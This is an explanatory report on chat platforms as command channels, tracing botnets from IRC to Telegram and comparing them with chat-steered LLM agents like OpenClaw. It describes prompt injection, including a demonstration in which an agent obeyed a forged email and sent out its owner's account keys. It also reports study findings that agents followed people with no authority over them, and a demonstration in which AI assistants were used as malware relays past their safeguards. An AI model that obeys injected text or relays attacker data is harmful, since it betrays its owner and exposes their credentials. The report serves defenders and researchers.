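# Chat platforms as command channels: from botnets to LLM agents

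## What is a command channel, and why can a chat platform serve as one?

A command channel carries orders to a program on a remote computer and returns the results. Security writers usually call it command and control, or C2. People who hijack computers have long built these channels on services meant for conversation, first Internet Relay Chat (IRC), then social media and messaging apps such as Telegram. Since early 2026, many people without criminal intent have adopted a similar setup. They message a large language model through WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord, and the model runs programs and edits files on their own computer.

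### Bots, botnets and operators

In computer security, a bot is a program that runs on a compromised machine (one somebody has broken into) and carries out orders from elsewhere. The person giving the orders is the operator, and the machines under one operator make up a botnet. *Tracking Botnets* (Provos, 2007) lists three parts of a bot: a facility for remote control, a set of commands, and a way of spreading to other machines. A worm has only the last of these, so nobody controls it once it starts copying itself from machine to machine. The botnets Provos tracked ranged from a few hundred machines to about 40,000. Their operators used them to send spam, steal identities and, very often, flood a target with so much traffic that it stopped working.

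The first bots were harmless programs on IRC that offered other users simple games or passed on messages. The word partly keeps this meaning on Telegram and Discord, where developers can register an account that a program runs in place of a person. Both platforms call this account a bot, but "bot account" is a better name because it is only an identity on a chat platform, whereas a bot in the security sense is software on a victim's computer. The two get confused because an operator can use a bot account to reach bots.

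IRC is a simple chat system from the late 1980s. Someone runs a server. Users connect to it, pick a nickname and join channels, which are named rooms where each message goes at once to everyone present. Each channel has a topic, a line of text that newcomers see when they enter.

### One order through an IRC channel

Suppose an operator wants a botnet to flood a website. Each bot has already connected to an IRC server whose address the operator built into the program. The address is usually a domain name, so that the operator can point it at a different server if the first one goes down. The bot has supplied a password if the server or channel requires one, and has taken a nickname that it generated by a rule. In one log that Provos prints, the nicknames consist of a country code and a number. After joining the channel, the bot waits for instructions. Most bots of the period did not even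 spread until they were instructed to.

The operator logs in with a password and types one line that names the kind of attack, the target and the duration. The server copies the line to every bot in the channel. Each bot matches it against a built-in list of commands and starts sending traffic. Afterwards the bots report back in the same channel. In the log, eight bots report one line each, with rates between 488 and 1,752 kilobytes per second.

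The operator can also put the order in the channel's topic, so machines that join later receive it on arrival.

Orders that arrive this way are pushed. The bot keeps a connection open and receives each order as soon as the operator sends it. Other bots pull their orders by contacting a web server at intervals, much as a browser would. In the example that Provos dissects, the request carries a random identifier, the operating system, the type of internet connection and the local time, and the server's answer contains the command. Pulling is slower, since an order has to wait for the next request, but it is harder to spot because web requests are much more common than IRC connections.

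In both designs the compromised machine makes the connection. Home routers and company firewalls generally block incoming connections and allow outgoing ones, so an operator who tried to connect to each bot directly would mostly fail. The operator and the bots need a third place that both can connect to, and a chat platform can serve as one. It has a stable address, copies one message to any number of readers, carries replies back, and attaches a name to every sender. It already does all of this for ordinary users, and it delivers messages the same way whether the reader is a person or a program.

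### One message through a chat-steered agent

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as a shell (a text interface for running commands on a computer), files, email or a browser, so it can act over several steps. A chat-steered agent takes its instructions through a messaging app. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that, according to freeCodeCamp, collected 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week in late January 2026. The owner of a chat-steered agent is the person who sets it up and has authority over it.

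OpenClaw's central component is the gateway, a program that runs continuously and passes messages between the chat apps, the model and the tools. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway holds all of a machine's connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. Nous Research's *Gateway Internals* describes the same arrangement for Hermes Agent, a rival program that supports more than twenty platforms.

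freeCodeCamp works through a homely case in which the owner sends a WhatsApp message asking how much this month's phone bill is. The message travels to WhatsApp's servers and from there to the gateway, which WhatsApp treats as one more linked device of the kind people use to read their messages on a laptop. The gateway turns the message into a standard form, so that a text from Slack and a voice note from WhatsApp look alike from then on, and assigns it to a conversation. Then it assembles what the model will see: general instructions, the owner's own instruction files, a short list of available skills, the conversation so far and the new message. The model has no other knowledge of who is asking or what it can do.

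All this goes to the model, which in most installations runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model can respond with text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular inputs. Here it calls the browser tool to open the phone company's website. The gateway checks that the request has the right form, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then makes the next tool call. The agent repeats this cycle to find the login fields, sign in with stored credentials, open the billing page and read the balance. When the model produces plain text instead of another tool call, the gateway sends that text to the owner over WhatsApp. The message includes the amount, the due date and a comparison with last month.

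One short message can start a lot of work. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* gives a default limit of 48 hours for each attempt by a model. OpenClaw normally handles messages in the same conversation one at a time so that two runs do not interfere with each other, but the owner can choose a setting that adds new messages to the current run to redirect it.

Telegram works slightly differently from WhatsApp. The owner creates a bot account and receives a bot token, the secret string that lets a program act as that account. The gateway then fetches messages by long polling, which OpenClaw's *Telegram* lists as the default method. The gateway requests new messages, and Telegram holds the request open until there is one. Orders are technically pulled, but they arrive about as fast as pushed ones, so the distinction between pulling and pushing matters somewhat less on modern platforms.

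### Instructions, memory and the heartbeat

A bot waiting in an IRC channel has its command list and perhaps a topic to read. A chat-steered agent has much more to draw on, most of it in ordinary text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the main ones are AGENTS.md, which holds operating instructions; SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona and limits; and USER.md, which records the owner's preferences and current projects. The gateway loads these at the start of every session. The agent also keeps a daily memory log and, optionally, a file of lasting facts and decisions called MEMORY.md. OpenClaw advises loading MEMORY.md only in the owner's private conversation, never in group chats.

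The agent can rewrite these files. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to Discord, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. They note that an agent may change even its own operating instructions during a conversation. A chat message can therefore still affect the agent after the conversation ends, if the agent writes it into a file that the gateway loads again later.

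Two mechanisms let the agent act when nobody has written to it. One is the scheduled job, such as a briefing every morning at seven, which can send its output to a chat. The gateway, not the model, manages the schedule. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the gateway stores the schedule in a database, so a restart does not erase it.

The other is the heartbeat, a periodic self-check. Every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, the gateway sends the model a fixed text where a user's message would normally go. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the text tells the model to follow a short checklist if there is one, and to return an agreed silent reply if nothing needs attention. The gateway discards that reply and sends any other to the owner as a direct message. When Shapira and colleagues ran their agents, the checklist was a file called HEARTBEAT.md;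 OpenClaw has since moved it into a notepad attached to the scheduler.

In a normal installation, the heartbeat's checklist is on the same machine as the gateway, and the owner or the agent wrote it. The gateway is therefore not fetching commands from anybody, though the heartbeat looks rather like a bot polling for orders. The material the checklist points to, such as an inbox, can come from outside.

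Shapira and colleagues found that their agents hardly ever used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal unprompted, and asked people for detailed instructions even after being told to act alone. The study dates from February 2026 and used the models of the time and a scheduler that often failed to fire, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would behave. It is still useful as a description of how people used these agents, because most of what the agents did began with a person writing a message in a channel.

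### Bot and agent side by side

The table sets a typical IRC bot against an OpenClaw agent that its owner installed.

| | Bot in an IRC channel | Owner's agent (OpenClaw) |
|---|---|---|
| Who installed it | An attacker, without the victim's consent | The owner |
| Who may command it | The operator, after logging in | The owner, and accounts the owner has approved |
| Form of an order | A fixed command from a built-in list | Free text in any wording |
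| What the program can do | Flood, spy and spread; download and run further programs | Whatever its tools and permissions allow: files, shell, browser, messages |
| Who can see the traffic | Whoever runs the IRC server, and anyone who gets into the channel | The chat platform, unless messages are end-to-end encrypted; the model provider, unless the model runs locally |

OpenClaw's *Security* describes default settings that limit who may command the agent. Most chat connections reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message. Group chats use an allowlist, a list of accounts whose messages the agent may treat as instructions.

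Bots and LLM agents are closer in capability than they look. Nearly every bot has an update command that makes it download and run a file, which lets an operator do anything the machine is capable of. Unless the owner restricts them, OpenClaw's core tools let it read, write and edit files and run commands, which gives it a similar reach. To make a bot do something new, its operator has to write or obtain a program, whereas an agent's owner only has to describe the result and the model works out the steps.

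Third parties can often read the traffic of both botnets and LLM agents. Provos describes how researchers took the server address, channel name and passwords from a captured bot, joined the channel with an ordinary IRC client and logged every command. In a botnet of fewer than about fifty machines, the operator might notice that the newcomer never answered commands, but in a large one it usually went unnoticed. An outsider can't join a private WhatsApp conversation this way. However, unless the owner runs a model on local hardware, the model provider receives the assembled context at every step, including the owner's instructions, parts of the agent's memory and the contents of whatever it has just read.

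The third row shows the difference with the largest consequences. A bot treats a line of text as an order only if it matches the command list and ignores everything else, so a web page that it downloads cannot give it instructions. A language model has no such list. It receives the owner's request, the instruction files, and the text of an email or a web page all as words in its context, and it has to infer from those words what somebody wants done and whether that person has the authority to ask for it.

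This makes prompt injection possible, in which text placed in material a model reads makes it follow someone other than its user. For example, an email might contain an instruction for any AI system that opens it to send a file to a stranger's address. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that even if only the owner can message the agent, the search results, web pages, attachments and documents it reads can carry hostile instructions. freeCodeCamp recounts a demonstration by Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk, in which an OpenClaw agent received a forged email requesting its configuration file. The agent replied with the whole file, including the keys to its owner's accounts with other services.

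### Obedient, captured and attacker-installed agents

The chat, gateway, model and tools can be identical in three different situations, and most confused discussion of agents as malware comes from failing to distinguish those situations.

An agent ordinarily obeys its owner, who chose to install it, knows that it is there and can switch it off. OpenClaw is designed for this case, assuming a personal assistant with one trusted party per gateway, and tells people who do not trust one another to use separate gateways. Such an agent has a command channel, and its network diagram might look a lot like that of a botnet with one machine, but that does not make it malware. System administrators have always controlled distant computers over a network, and such control is an intrusion only when the machine's owner has not permitted it. An owner's agent may be careless or badly secured, and it may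 do damage by mistake, but these are faults in a legitimate tool.

A captured agent is one that its owner installed but that now follows someone else's instructions. An attacker can capture an agent through prompt injection, by stealing the owner's chat account and giving orders in the owner's name, or simply by asking. Shapira and colleagues recorded failures in which agents carried out requests from people with no authority over them. Capture can be hard to detect because the machine may contain only software that the owner installed on purpose, so a scan for known malware would find nothing.

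In the remaining case, an attacker installs the agent on a compromised machine. Attackers have been doing this since early 2026, and they don't need to write new software because the leading agents are free to download. GT-bots did something similar in the IRC era. They communicated through mIRC, a popular and reputable Windows chat program, which ran with its window hidden and the attacker's scripts loaded, so the victim didn't know it was running. An agent that an attacker installs has an operator but no owner. It is a bot, whatever model it uses, because it runs on a compromised machine and carries out orders from elsewhere.

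## Why did botnet operators use IRC, then social media and Telegram?

The makers of GT-bots built them on a chat program because they and most of their victims spent their time on IRC. Habit mattered more in the early history than technical merit did. Operators began to leave IRC when defenders learned to watch it. From about 2009, some turned to social media because they had found that another company's popular website could hide their commands better than their own server could.

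### Helpful bots and channel wars

To keep order in an IRC channel, a few users hold rights to eject people, ban them and change the settings. IRC calls these users "channel operators", but this report calls them "moderators" to avoid confusion with botnet operators. An IRC network consists of many linked servers, and in the past, if a moderator's server crashed, the rights passed automatically to someone else in the channel. A program could guard the channel more reliably than a person. The best known was Eggdrop, which Robey Pointer wrote in 1993 to watch a single channel, according to *The Evolution of Malicious IRC Bots* (Canavan, 2005). Eggdrop's "botnet" feature linked many copies of the program so that they could share ban lists, hand out rights and resist floods of junk messages together.

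The same fragility made channels easy to steal. Users with a grudge attacked servers to break the links between them, hoping to gain the moderator's rights during the disruption. They soon aimed similar scripts at individual people's computers. A contributor to the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network engineers, remembered large groups of linked Eggdrops flooding single users in 1998 or perhaps 1999.

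PrettyPark, which appeared in June 1999, was the first worm to use IRC for remote control, according to Canavan. It connected the victim's computer to an IRC server, through which the attacker could collect system details and dial-up passwords and replace the program with a newer version. GT-bots followed in late 2000. The chat program mIRC had gained a capable scripting language in early 1999, so an attacker needed only mIRC, some scripts and a few other tools. Canavan analyzes one such package, Aladinz, which consists of eight to twelve files and offers many ways to flood a target. People used these bots mostly to retaliate against other IRC users.

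IRC was adequate for commanding thousands of machines, but not ideal. The Honeynet Project (2005), a research group that studies attackers by letting them break into decoy computers, considered the protocol bloated for this purpose and thought a simpler one would have worked. But IRC server software was free and easy to set up, and many attackers had years of practice with it. The antivirus company Bitdefender adds that most ordinary IRC bots were open source, so anyone with average programming skills could make a harmless one malicious.

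Public IRC networks fought botnets, which could knock their servers offline. DALnet, one of the larger networks, set up a team that worked against them full time. The Honeynet Project remarks that only beginners ran botnets on public servers, since 1,200 users with nearly identical names, all reporting scan results in one channel, are easy to spot.

Most operators therefore moved to private IRC servers, usually on hacked machines with fast connections, where they had no moderators and could alter the server software, for instance to hide the list of bots in a channel. But private servers had no innocent users, so operators lost a protection they had on public networks, which nobody could shut down to get rid of one botnet because thousands of innocent people used them. The value of that protection became clear only later.

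### SDBot and Agobot

SDBot, which appeared at the start of 2002, did not need a separate chat program because it contained its own small IRC client. It compiled to a single file of less than 40 kilobytes. Its author released the source code and let anyone use it freely as long as they gave credit. The Honeynet Project thought the code was very poor but noted that attackers liked it anyway.

Agobot, from late 2002, was better organized. Its author divided it into modules, so adding a new command or a new way of breaking into Windows only required writing another module. The package included documentation, a to-do list, an open-source license and a photograph of a young man, presumably the author. It also listed prices for private versions, from $50 to $250 depending on updates and features, with a possible discount for people in poor countries.

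German police arrested a 21-year-old in the southern town of Waldshut on May 7, 2004, after Microsoft had helped to trace the code. The arrest made little difference because so many other people had the source code. Canavan, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, reports that it counted 1,167 new variants of Agobot in the first half of 2004 and 919 in the second. In the second half it also counted 4,288 new variants of Spybot, a descendant of SDBot, up from 345 a year earlier. These totals overstate how much new code people were writing, since some variants were old programs that attackers had compressed to hide them from virus scanners.

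By this time, operators could make money from botnets. Canavan reports operators renting them out for as much as $1,000 an attack. Advertisers' middlemen paid around 20 cents for each installation of their software, so an operator who put five such programs on each of 1,000 machines could expect another $1,000.

### The Honeynet Project's tracking study

The most complete public information about these botnets came from three computers in Germany. The Honeynet Project put two of them on ordinary dial-up connections, running a program that imitated Windows vulnerabilities and collected any malware that arrived. The third, at RWTH Aachen University, ran a real, unpatched copy of Windows 2000. Automated attacks compromised decoys like the third in less than ten minutes on average, and in one case within a few seconds.

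A filter between the Aachen machine and the internet let the newly installed bot connect to its IRC server but altered any traffic that looked like IRC commands, so the bot could not receive usable orders or harm anyone. Its attempt to connect still revealed everything an outsider needed to join the channel, and the researchers sent in their own fake bot, a program named drone, to record the operator's commands. They wiped and rebuilt the decoys every 24 hours.

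In four months the researchers tracked a little over 100 botnets, of which about 35 were still active when they published in March 2005. The smallest had a few hundred machines and the largest up to 50,000. The researchers saw 226,585 different internet addresses join the channels. From November 2004 through January 2005, they watched operators launch 226 flooding attacks on 99 targets, often home connections. Operators also had their bots download 329 different files, 201 of which a virus scanner recognized as malware.

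The Honeynet Project estimated from the address count that attackers controlled more than a million computers worldwide. The estimate is loose. The count missed computers because many servers concealed who was joining, but it also included some machines more than once, because it covered several months and a dial-up computer usually gets a new address each time it connects. The record of attacks is more reliable because the researchers read the attack orders as operators gave them.

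The operators did not seem especially skilled. One lost about 3,000 bots by ordering them to install a new version that used a nickname his own server rejected. Operators also stole bots from one another. The bots' way of deciding whose orders to accept was weak, so anyone who learned a botnet's passwords could tell its bots to install different software and report elsewhere. The researchers saw one operator take over the machines of another botnet that seemed abandoned.

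### Leaving IRC for the web and peer-to-peer networks

The study showed researchers and rival operators how much they could learn from one captured bot. By 2007 many operators were moving off IRC. *Botnet Tracking*, by Jose Nazario of the security company Arbor Networks, attributes the move partly to growing interest from researchers and partly to competition between operators. Nazario observed botnets through Bladerunner, a tracking program that could stay connected to more than 100 of them at once and answer common commands as a real bot would.

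IRC traffic was also easy to identify and block. Few companies needed IRC, so an administrator could close its usual ports (the numbered entry points a computer uses to keep services apart) without drawing complaints. An operator could switch to an unusual port, but heavy IRC traffic there was a sign of infection, and Canavan advised administrators to look for it. The botnet also depended on one server or a small group of linked servers. If the hosting company disconnected the server and the domain registrar locked its name, the bots could no longer receive orders.

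Operators tried hard to keep researchers out. They released special versions of a bot into networks they suspected of being decoys, and if the details turned up in a public malware report, they knew which networks to avoid. They also banned visitors who behaved oddly and flooded some of them. Judging by Nazario's own figures, researchers seem to have seen only a small part of botnet activity. Arbor's sensors had registered over 102,000 flooding attacks, and the logs of Shadowserver, a volunteer group that tracked botnets, contained the matching orders for about 2 percent of them. Both collections had large gaps, so the real share could be different.

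Bots that pulled their orders from a web server got around the closed ports, since few companies can do without web traffic. The operator could also program the server to reject any visitor whose request was not exactly right, or to send it false information. But the operator could still lose the server.

Peer-to-peer designs addressed that last problem by having bots pass data to each other without a central server, a technique already familiar from file-sharing programs. The Storm worm used the protocol of one such program, eDonkey, to send updates between bots, and Nugache did something similar. Nazario found these networks hard to map and harder to take down, and traced them mainly to spam operations, which earn money only while the botnet stays up. But they needed more complex software than IRC bots did, and a researcher could still watch the network from inside by letting a decoy become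 infected.

Web-based bots' traffic looked ordinary, but it went to an address that nobody else had any reason to visit. Once defenders knew the address, they could block it without inconveniencing anyone. Operators therefore turned to sites that many people already used.

### The Twitter account of August 2009

On August 13, 2009, Nazario came across a Twitter account named upd4t3 whose posts looked like random letters and numbers but were web links in a simple encoding. Goodin (2009) reported the find the same day in *Twitter transformed into botnet command channel*. An infected computer read the account's public feed, decoded the latest link and followed it to new instructions or a program to download and run.

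*Hacker used Twitter to control infected PCs* (Robertson, 2009) put the size of one Twitter-controlled botnet at only a couple of hundred computers, mostly in Brazil. Symantec said the computers downloaded a password stealer. It compared the feed to a configuration file because the sample it examined read the feed only once. Nazario told SC Magazine that the operator used Twitter to renew the malware every few hours to stay ahead of antivirus programs. In either case, reading a public feed sends nothing back to the person who posts on it, so the stolen passwords had to leave by another route.

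This was worth copying because the traffic went to Twitter's address. Nazario said in Datamation's *Twitter Security Holes Red Flag for IT* that it looked like legitimate visits to a legitimate website and might well get past a company's defenses. An administrator could easily block an obscure server in Brazil, but blocking Twitter meant cutting off every employee who used it. The operator also paid nothing for the service and had no server to maintain.

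The drawback was that the orders were stored by a company that could read them and did not want to carry them. Twitter suspended the account almost at once. According to SonicWall's *New Botnet controlled via Twitter* (2009), the operator had used the same name on Tumblr and on Jaiku, another site for short posts, and both suspended it too. A private IRC server might have stayed online for weeks while researchers argued with its hosting company.

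Operators have faced the same tradeoff on every platform since. A busy, trusted service hides their commands for free and is hard for defenders to block without disrupting legitimate use, but its owner can find and close their accounts. Much of their later work aimed to keep those advantages without losing the accounts. Few operators tried social networks at first, since a single fixed account was no harder to lose than a single fixed server. Nearly a year later, *How Attackers Use Social Networks for Command and Control Operations* (Prince, 2010) found the tactic still quite rare.

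### HAMMERTOSS and the disposable account

One answer was to change accounts constantly. In early 2015 the security company FireEye found malware that looked for a different Twitter account every day. FireEye's *HAMMERTOSS* (2015) attributes it to a hacking group called APT29. FireEye suspected that the Russian government sponsored the group, partly because the group stopped work on Russian holidays.

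HAMMERTOSS calculated a Twitter account name from a fixed word and the day's date. The operator used the same formula to predict which name the malware would look for. To give an order, the operator registered that day's name and posted a message. On other days the account did not exist, and the malware tried the next day's name. Each copy could go through hundreds of names a year, while the operator registered only a few. Closing a previous day's account did not disrupt the operation, because neither side planned to use it again.

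The post contained a link and a tag. The link led to a page with a picture, which was on GitHub in the example that FireEye analyzed. The picture looked normal, but its file also contained an encrypted order after the end of the image. The tag contained the order's position in the file and a few characters that completed the decryption key. The rest of the key was inside the malware. An investigator who found only the picture or only the post could not read the order. After carrying out the order, HAMMERTOSS could upload stolen files to an ordinary cloud storage account, where the operator collected them.

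Each stage used a service that many offices allow, and some of the connections were encrypted, which made them harder to inspect. The developers also set HAMMERTOSS to make contact only on weekdays, when a visit to Twitter would not stand out. The combination of these techniques made it hard to trace, though FireEye pointed out that none of them was new. MiniDuke, another suspected Russian tool, and Flashback, which infected Macs, had already received orders through Twitter.

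This channel was too slow for a flooding business, because the operator had to prepare each order ahead of time and a missed day meant waiting for the next. Delay hardly mattered to APT29, which wanted information from selected organizations and probably kept HAMMERTOSS in reserve in case defenders found its two main tools. The channel also had a limited weakness. Anyone who obtained a copy of the malware and worked out its formula could predict that copy's future account names, although other copies would use different ones.

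### Telegram and two-way control

Telegram had a different advantage, convenience. It gives developers a free, documented way to connect a program to a chat, and a bot account doesn't need its own phone number. A bot gives an attacker a two-way command channel that carries files and can be run from a phone.

Criminals in Iran were using Telegram to control malware by 2017. IRRAT was an Android trojan, meaning malware that poses as a useful app. It usually claimed to show people how many others had viewed their Telegram profile, which Telegram does not reveal. It received commands through a Telegram bot account but sent contact lists, text messages and photographs to separate web servers. Defenders could recognize and block only those servers.

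The phone malware TeleRAT used Telegram both to receive orders and to send back everything it stole. Nigam and Wilhoit (2018), in *TeleRAT*, found it while sorting through samples of IRRAT for Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team. It checked for new orders every 4.6 seconds, and many of the commands were phrases in Persian. An operator could get the phone's location, take a picture with either camera, record sound, or make the phone vibrate for up to ten minutes. Someone watching the network would have seen a phone in Iran connecting to Telegram, which was not unusual.

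The developers had put the bot token inside the app, though, because the app more or less needed it to log in. Nigam and Wilhoit extracted the token and used it to request the bot account's recent messages, which Telegram keeps for 24 hours. They recovered past commands, and the usernames of four people who had sent them, from the accounts that still responded. The stolen files also included a photograph that appears to show one of the operators testing the malware at a desk. IRC bots had the same flaw, since they carried the passwords to their own channel, but TeleRAT exposed more about its operators because Telegram attached a name to each command.

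By the mid-2020s state agencies were using the same method. In March 2026 the FBI warned that hackers working for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security were controlling malware through Telegram bot accounts. Their targets were Iranian dissidents, journalists opposed to the government and members of other opposition groups around the world. A later alert, the FBI's *Update on Government of Iran Cyber Actors’ Deployment of Telegram C2*, named the malware HEAVYGRAM and analyzed seven samples. The hackers had been using it since autumn 2023, more than two years before the first public warning.

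The attacks started with a message on Telegram, WhatsApp or Instagram offering technical help. Victims who accepted either installed AnyDesk, a legitimate program for controlling a computer remotely, or opened what they took to be an installer. One sample imitated the paid version of Pictory, an AI video maker, with a login screen and a page of subscription plans. Another was disguised as an authenticator for Telegram. While the victim clicked through the imitation, the Pictory sample unpacked a second program and set Windows' antivirus software to ignore the folders involved, including the one where Telegram saves its downloads.

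The second program connected to a Telegram bot account, through which the hackers could take screenshots and copy files. According to The Record's *FBI warns of Russian, Iranian cyber activity involving messaging platforms*, it could also record audio. The FBI found that the hackers had often tailored the disguise to the victim's habits, which suggests that they studied people before writing to them. The hackers aimed partly to embarrass their victims. According to HSToday's *Iranian Cyber Actors Using Telegram for Malware Delivery, FBI FLASH Warns*, the FBI judged that some of the private material published in July 2025 by Handala Hack, an online persona that the FBI links to the ministry, came from this malware.

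Hive Pro's *Iranian MOIS Leverages Telegram-Based C2 in Espionage Campaign Targeting Dissidents* names MuddyWater, Prince of Persia and RedKitten as other Iranian groups that made the same choice. MuddyWater, which also has links to the ministry, was using a Telegram bot account by January 2026. Prince of Persia, active since 2007, had replaced an old file-transfer server with Telegram by September 2025. With that much experience and a government's money, the group presumably could have kept running its own servers, so the switch suggests that Telegram provides good cover.

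How well Telegram hides command traffic depends on who the victim is. Many Iranian dissidents use Telegram every day, so one more connection to it from their computers doesn't stand out. In a government office, the same connection may be suspicious. Azerbaijan's Computer Emergency Response Center's *Telegram Bot API Exploited in Multi-Stage Cyberattack Against Government Institutions* advises security teams to investigate traffic to Telegram's bot API from any government workstation that has no work reason to use Telegram. An office with no such need could block Telegram entirely with very little disruption.

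### AI services as relays

Offices that could block Telegram without disrupting their work often need access to an AI company's services. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team was called to an organization where intruders had been present for several months, apparently to spy. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), published that November, explains how the intruders controlled some of their malware through OpenAI.

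OpenAI's Assistants API let developers build custom assistants, and it stored the assistants' descriptions and messages on OpenAI's servers. The SesameOp malware used that storage to receive commands and return results, without involving a language model. It logged in with a key that it carried and requested the list of assistants in the attacker's account. A word in an assistant's description indicated whether the malware should wait or collect a command. If there was a command, the malware fetched the message containing it, deleted both the message and the assistant from OpenAI's servers, and ran the command on the victim's machine. It then posted the result as a new message and created another assistant, labeled to show that a result was ready.

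The attacker encrypted traffic in both directions, so OpenAI was storing text it could not read. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI identified the account, disabled it and its key, and found that it had made only a limited number of these storage requests. An account that never uses the AI should stand out to a company looking for such accounts, but Microsoft's report gives no sign that OpenAI had noticed it before. A platform's owner can remove an operator from the first day, but may not do so until an outsider reports the account.

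Researchers have since shown a version with no account to remove. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (February 2026) describes a demonstration using two AI assistants, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot, which could open web pages on request and at the time didn't require a login. The researchers wrote a program that opened an assistant in a hidden browser window and asked it to summarize a page on a website they controlled, which posed as a fan club for Siamese cats. The program put information about the infected computer into the page's address, so the assistant delivered that information when it fetched the page. The assistant's summary included an order the researchers had planted on the page. In their test, the order opened the Windows calculator.

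Here a model did handle the message, but it only relayed it, without identifying what it contained. The victim's computer contacted only a well-known AI company. The assistants had some safeguards against passing on obviously suspicious data, but the researchers got around them by disguising the data. They reported the technique to Microsoft and xAI and present it as a demonstration, not as something they had caught criminals using.

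Defenders have no key to revoke or account to suspend in this design, as Check Point Research emphasizes, but the operator again needs a website, which its host can take down as it could in 2007. The AI company can also see the requests. It could refuse to open that site, or require people to log in before an assistant opens any page. A login requirement would inconvenience many honest visitors to stop a few attackers, the same problem an administrator faced in 2009 when deciding whether to block Twitter.

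## How did bots check that an order came from their operator?

An IRC server passes on every line typed in a channel, whoever typed it. Operators knew that rivals and researchers could get into their channels, so they needed bots that would obey only them. They started with passwords. Some later moved to digital signatures, which worked much better, but operators who adopted Telegram went back to something closer to a password.

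### Passwords on IRC

Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2006), in *A Multifaceted Approach to Understanding the Botnet Phenomenon*, tracked 192 IRC botnets over more than three months and described up to three logins in each. The bot used one password to connect to the IRC server and another to enter the channel. The operator then had to give the bots a password before they would carry out orders. The server and channel passwords were meant to keep outsiders from listening, while the operator's password protected the bots from takeover by rivals who got in anyway.

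None of these passwords stayed secret for long. The bot contained the server and channel passwords and normally sent them unencrypted, which is how the Honeynet Project got its own fake bot into many channels.

The operator typed the password into the channel, so an observer could read it there without extracting it from the program. *Command and Control Structures in Malware* (Dittrich and Dietrich, 2007) includes a log from February 2005 in which an operator logs in to a bot on a French-language computer. The password is visible in the log, and on the next line the bot confirms in Italian that it has accepted it. Fourteen seconds later, the operator is creating a folder on the victim's disk. Operators could tell their bots to accept a login silently, but this did not hide the password. The Honeynet Project explains the option as a way to save traffic, since 10,000 bots would otherwise all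 confirm at once.

Some bots also checked the nickname or host address of the person giving the order. The IRC server attaches both to each message, so this check was only as reliable as the server. Another user can often take a nickname while its usual holder is offline, and whoever runs a private server can change the addresses it shows.

Bots also executed commands in the channel's topic without requiring a login, which offered a way around the operator's password. Abu Rajab and colleagues used this when they had a captured bot but had never seen its operator log in. They connected the bot to their own IRC server, put commands in the topic and recorded the replies, and so learned enough of the bot's command language to imitate it. They would have needed permission to change the topic on the operator's server, but they had it automatically on their own, and the bot could not distinguish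 the two servers.

Rivals used the same weaknesses to steal botnets, as the Honeynet Project saw during its tracking study. The project described kaiten, a bot for Linux and Unix, as very easy to hijack because its login check was so weak. Operators could also get each other's passwords from machines they had both infected. Many bots could record their host machine's network traffic, which might include the other botnet's server address and passwords. The Honeynet Project knew of one home computer infected with 16 different bots.

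### The Torpig takeover

Torpig, a program that stole bank details from Windows computers, took its orders from a web server and did not require a password from its operator. It accepted any server at the right address that replied in the right format.

The command server's address changed every week. Each bot calculated a domain name from the date and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If none of those worked, it tried a name for that day, then a few fixed names. It used the first server that gave a valid reply as its command server until the next change. This protected the botnet against losing a domain, much as HAMMERTOSS later guarded against losing a Twitter account, but it worked only if the operators registered each name before anybody else did. They usually registered the .com name, and not far in advance.

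Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out the formula and bought the .com and .net names for the three weeks starting January 25, 2009. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) reports that the first machines connected on January 19, almost a week early, apparently because their clocks were wrong. Every twenty minutes, each bot uploaded what it had stolen, and the researchers' server returned a short acknowledgment. The bots scrambled these uploads, but other researchers had broken the method in late 2008. Each bot used its own identifier as the key and sent that identifier unencrypted.

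The researchers controlled the botnet for ten days and counted about 182,800 infected machines. In that time, 1,247,642 internet addresses contacted their server, nearly seven for each machine, and one computer changed its address 694 times. This gap is a further reason to distrust estimates based on counting addresses, such as the Honeynet Project's figure of a million compromised computers.

The bots delivered almost 70 gigabytes of data, including logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions and 1,660 credit and debit card numbers. Using Symantec's figures for black-market prices, the researchers valued ten days of financial data at between $83,000 and $8.3 million. We can't infer much about the operators' income from so wide a range. A domain name cost $5 to $10 a year at the time, and a rival gang that had decoded the protocol could have collected the same data for that price.

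The researchers could also have given the bots orders, because a Torpig server could send out a new configuration file with different backup servers and a different list of banks to attack. They never sent one, in case it disrupted something important, such as a hospital computer, and they decided against telling the bots to uninstall themselves for much the same reason. But they had to keep answering the bots, because bots that got no reply would have moved on to the .biz names, which the criminals did own.

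The researchers lost control on February 4, when Torpig's operators replaced it with a version that calculated different domain names. They did this through Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig on the victims' machines, which had its own command channel with much stronger encryption. Several months later they gave Torpig the same communication protocol as Mebroot, which made Torpig's server harder to imitate. Most of the same researchers wrote in *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (2011) that they could not tell whether this change was a response to their work or a routine update. Roughly 50,000 infected machines were still online at any one time in November 2009, about as many as during the takeover.

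### Orders that only the operator can sign

Encryption alone would not have solved this problem. In 2004, a version of Agobot called Phatbot used WASTE, an encrypted chat system, but its author removed the encryption. Dittrich and Dietrich connect the removal with the difficulty of distributing keys. If every bot has the same key, anyone who captures one bot has the key to the whole botnet. If every bot has a different key, the operator has to deliver and keep track of thousands of keys.

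A digital signature avoids the problem by using two keys. The operator signs each order with a private key, which never leaves the operator's hands. Every bot carries a copy of the public key, which can only check signatures. A researcher who takes a bot apart finds the public key and can confirm that an order is genuine, but can't sign a new one.

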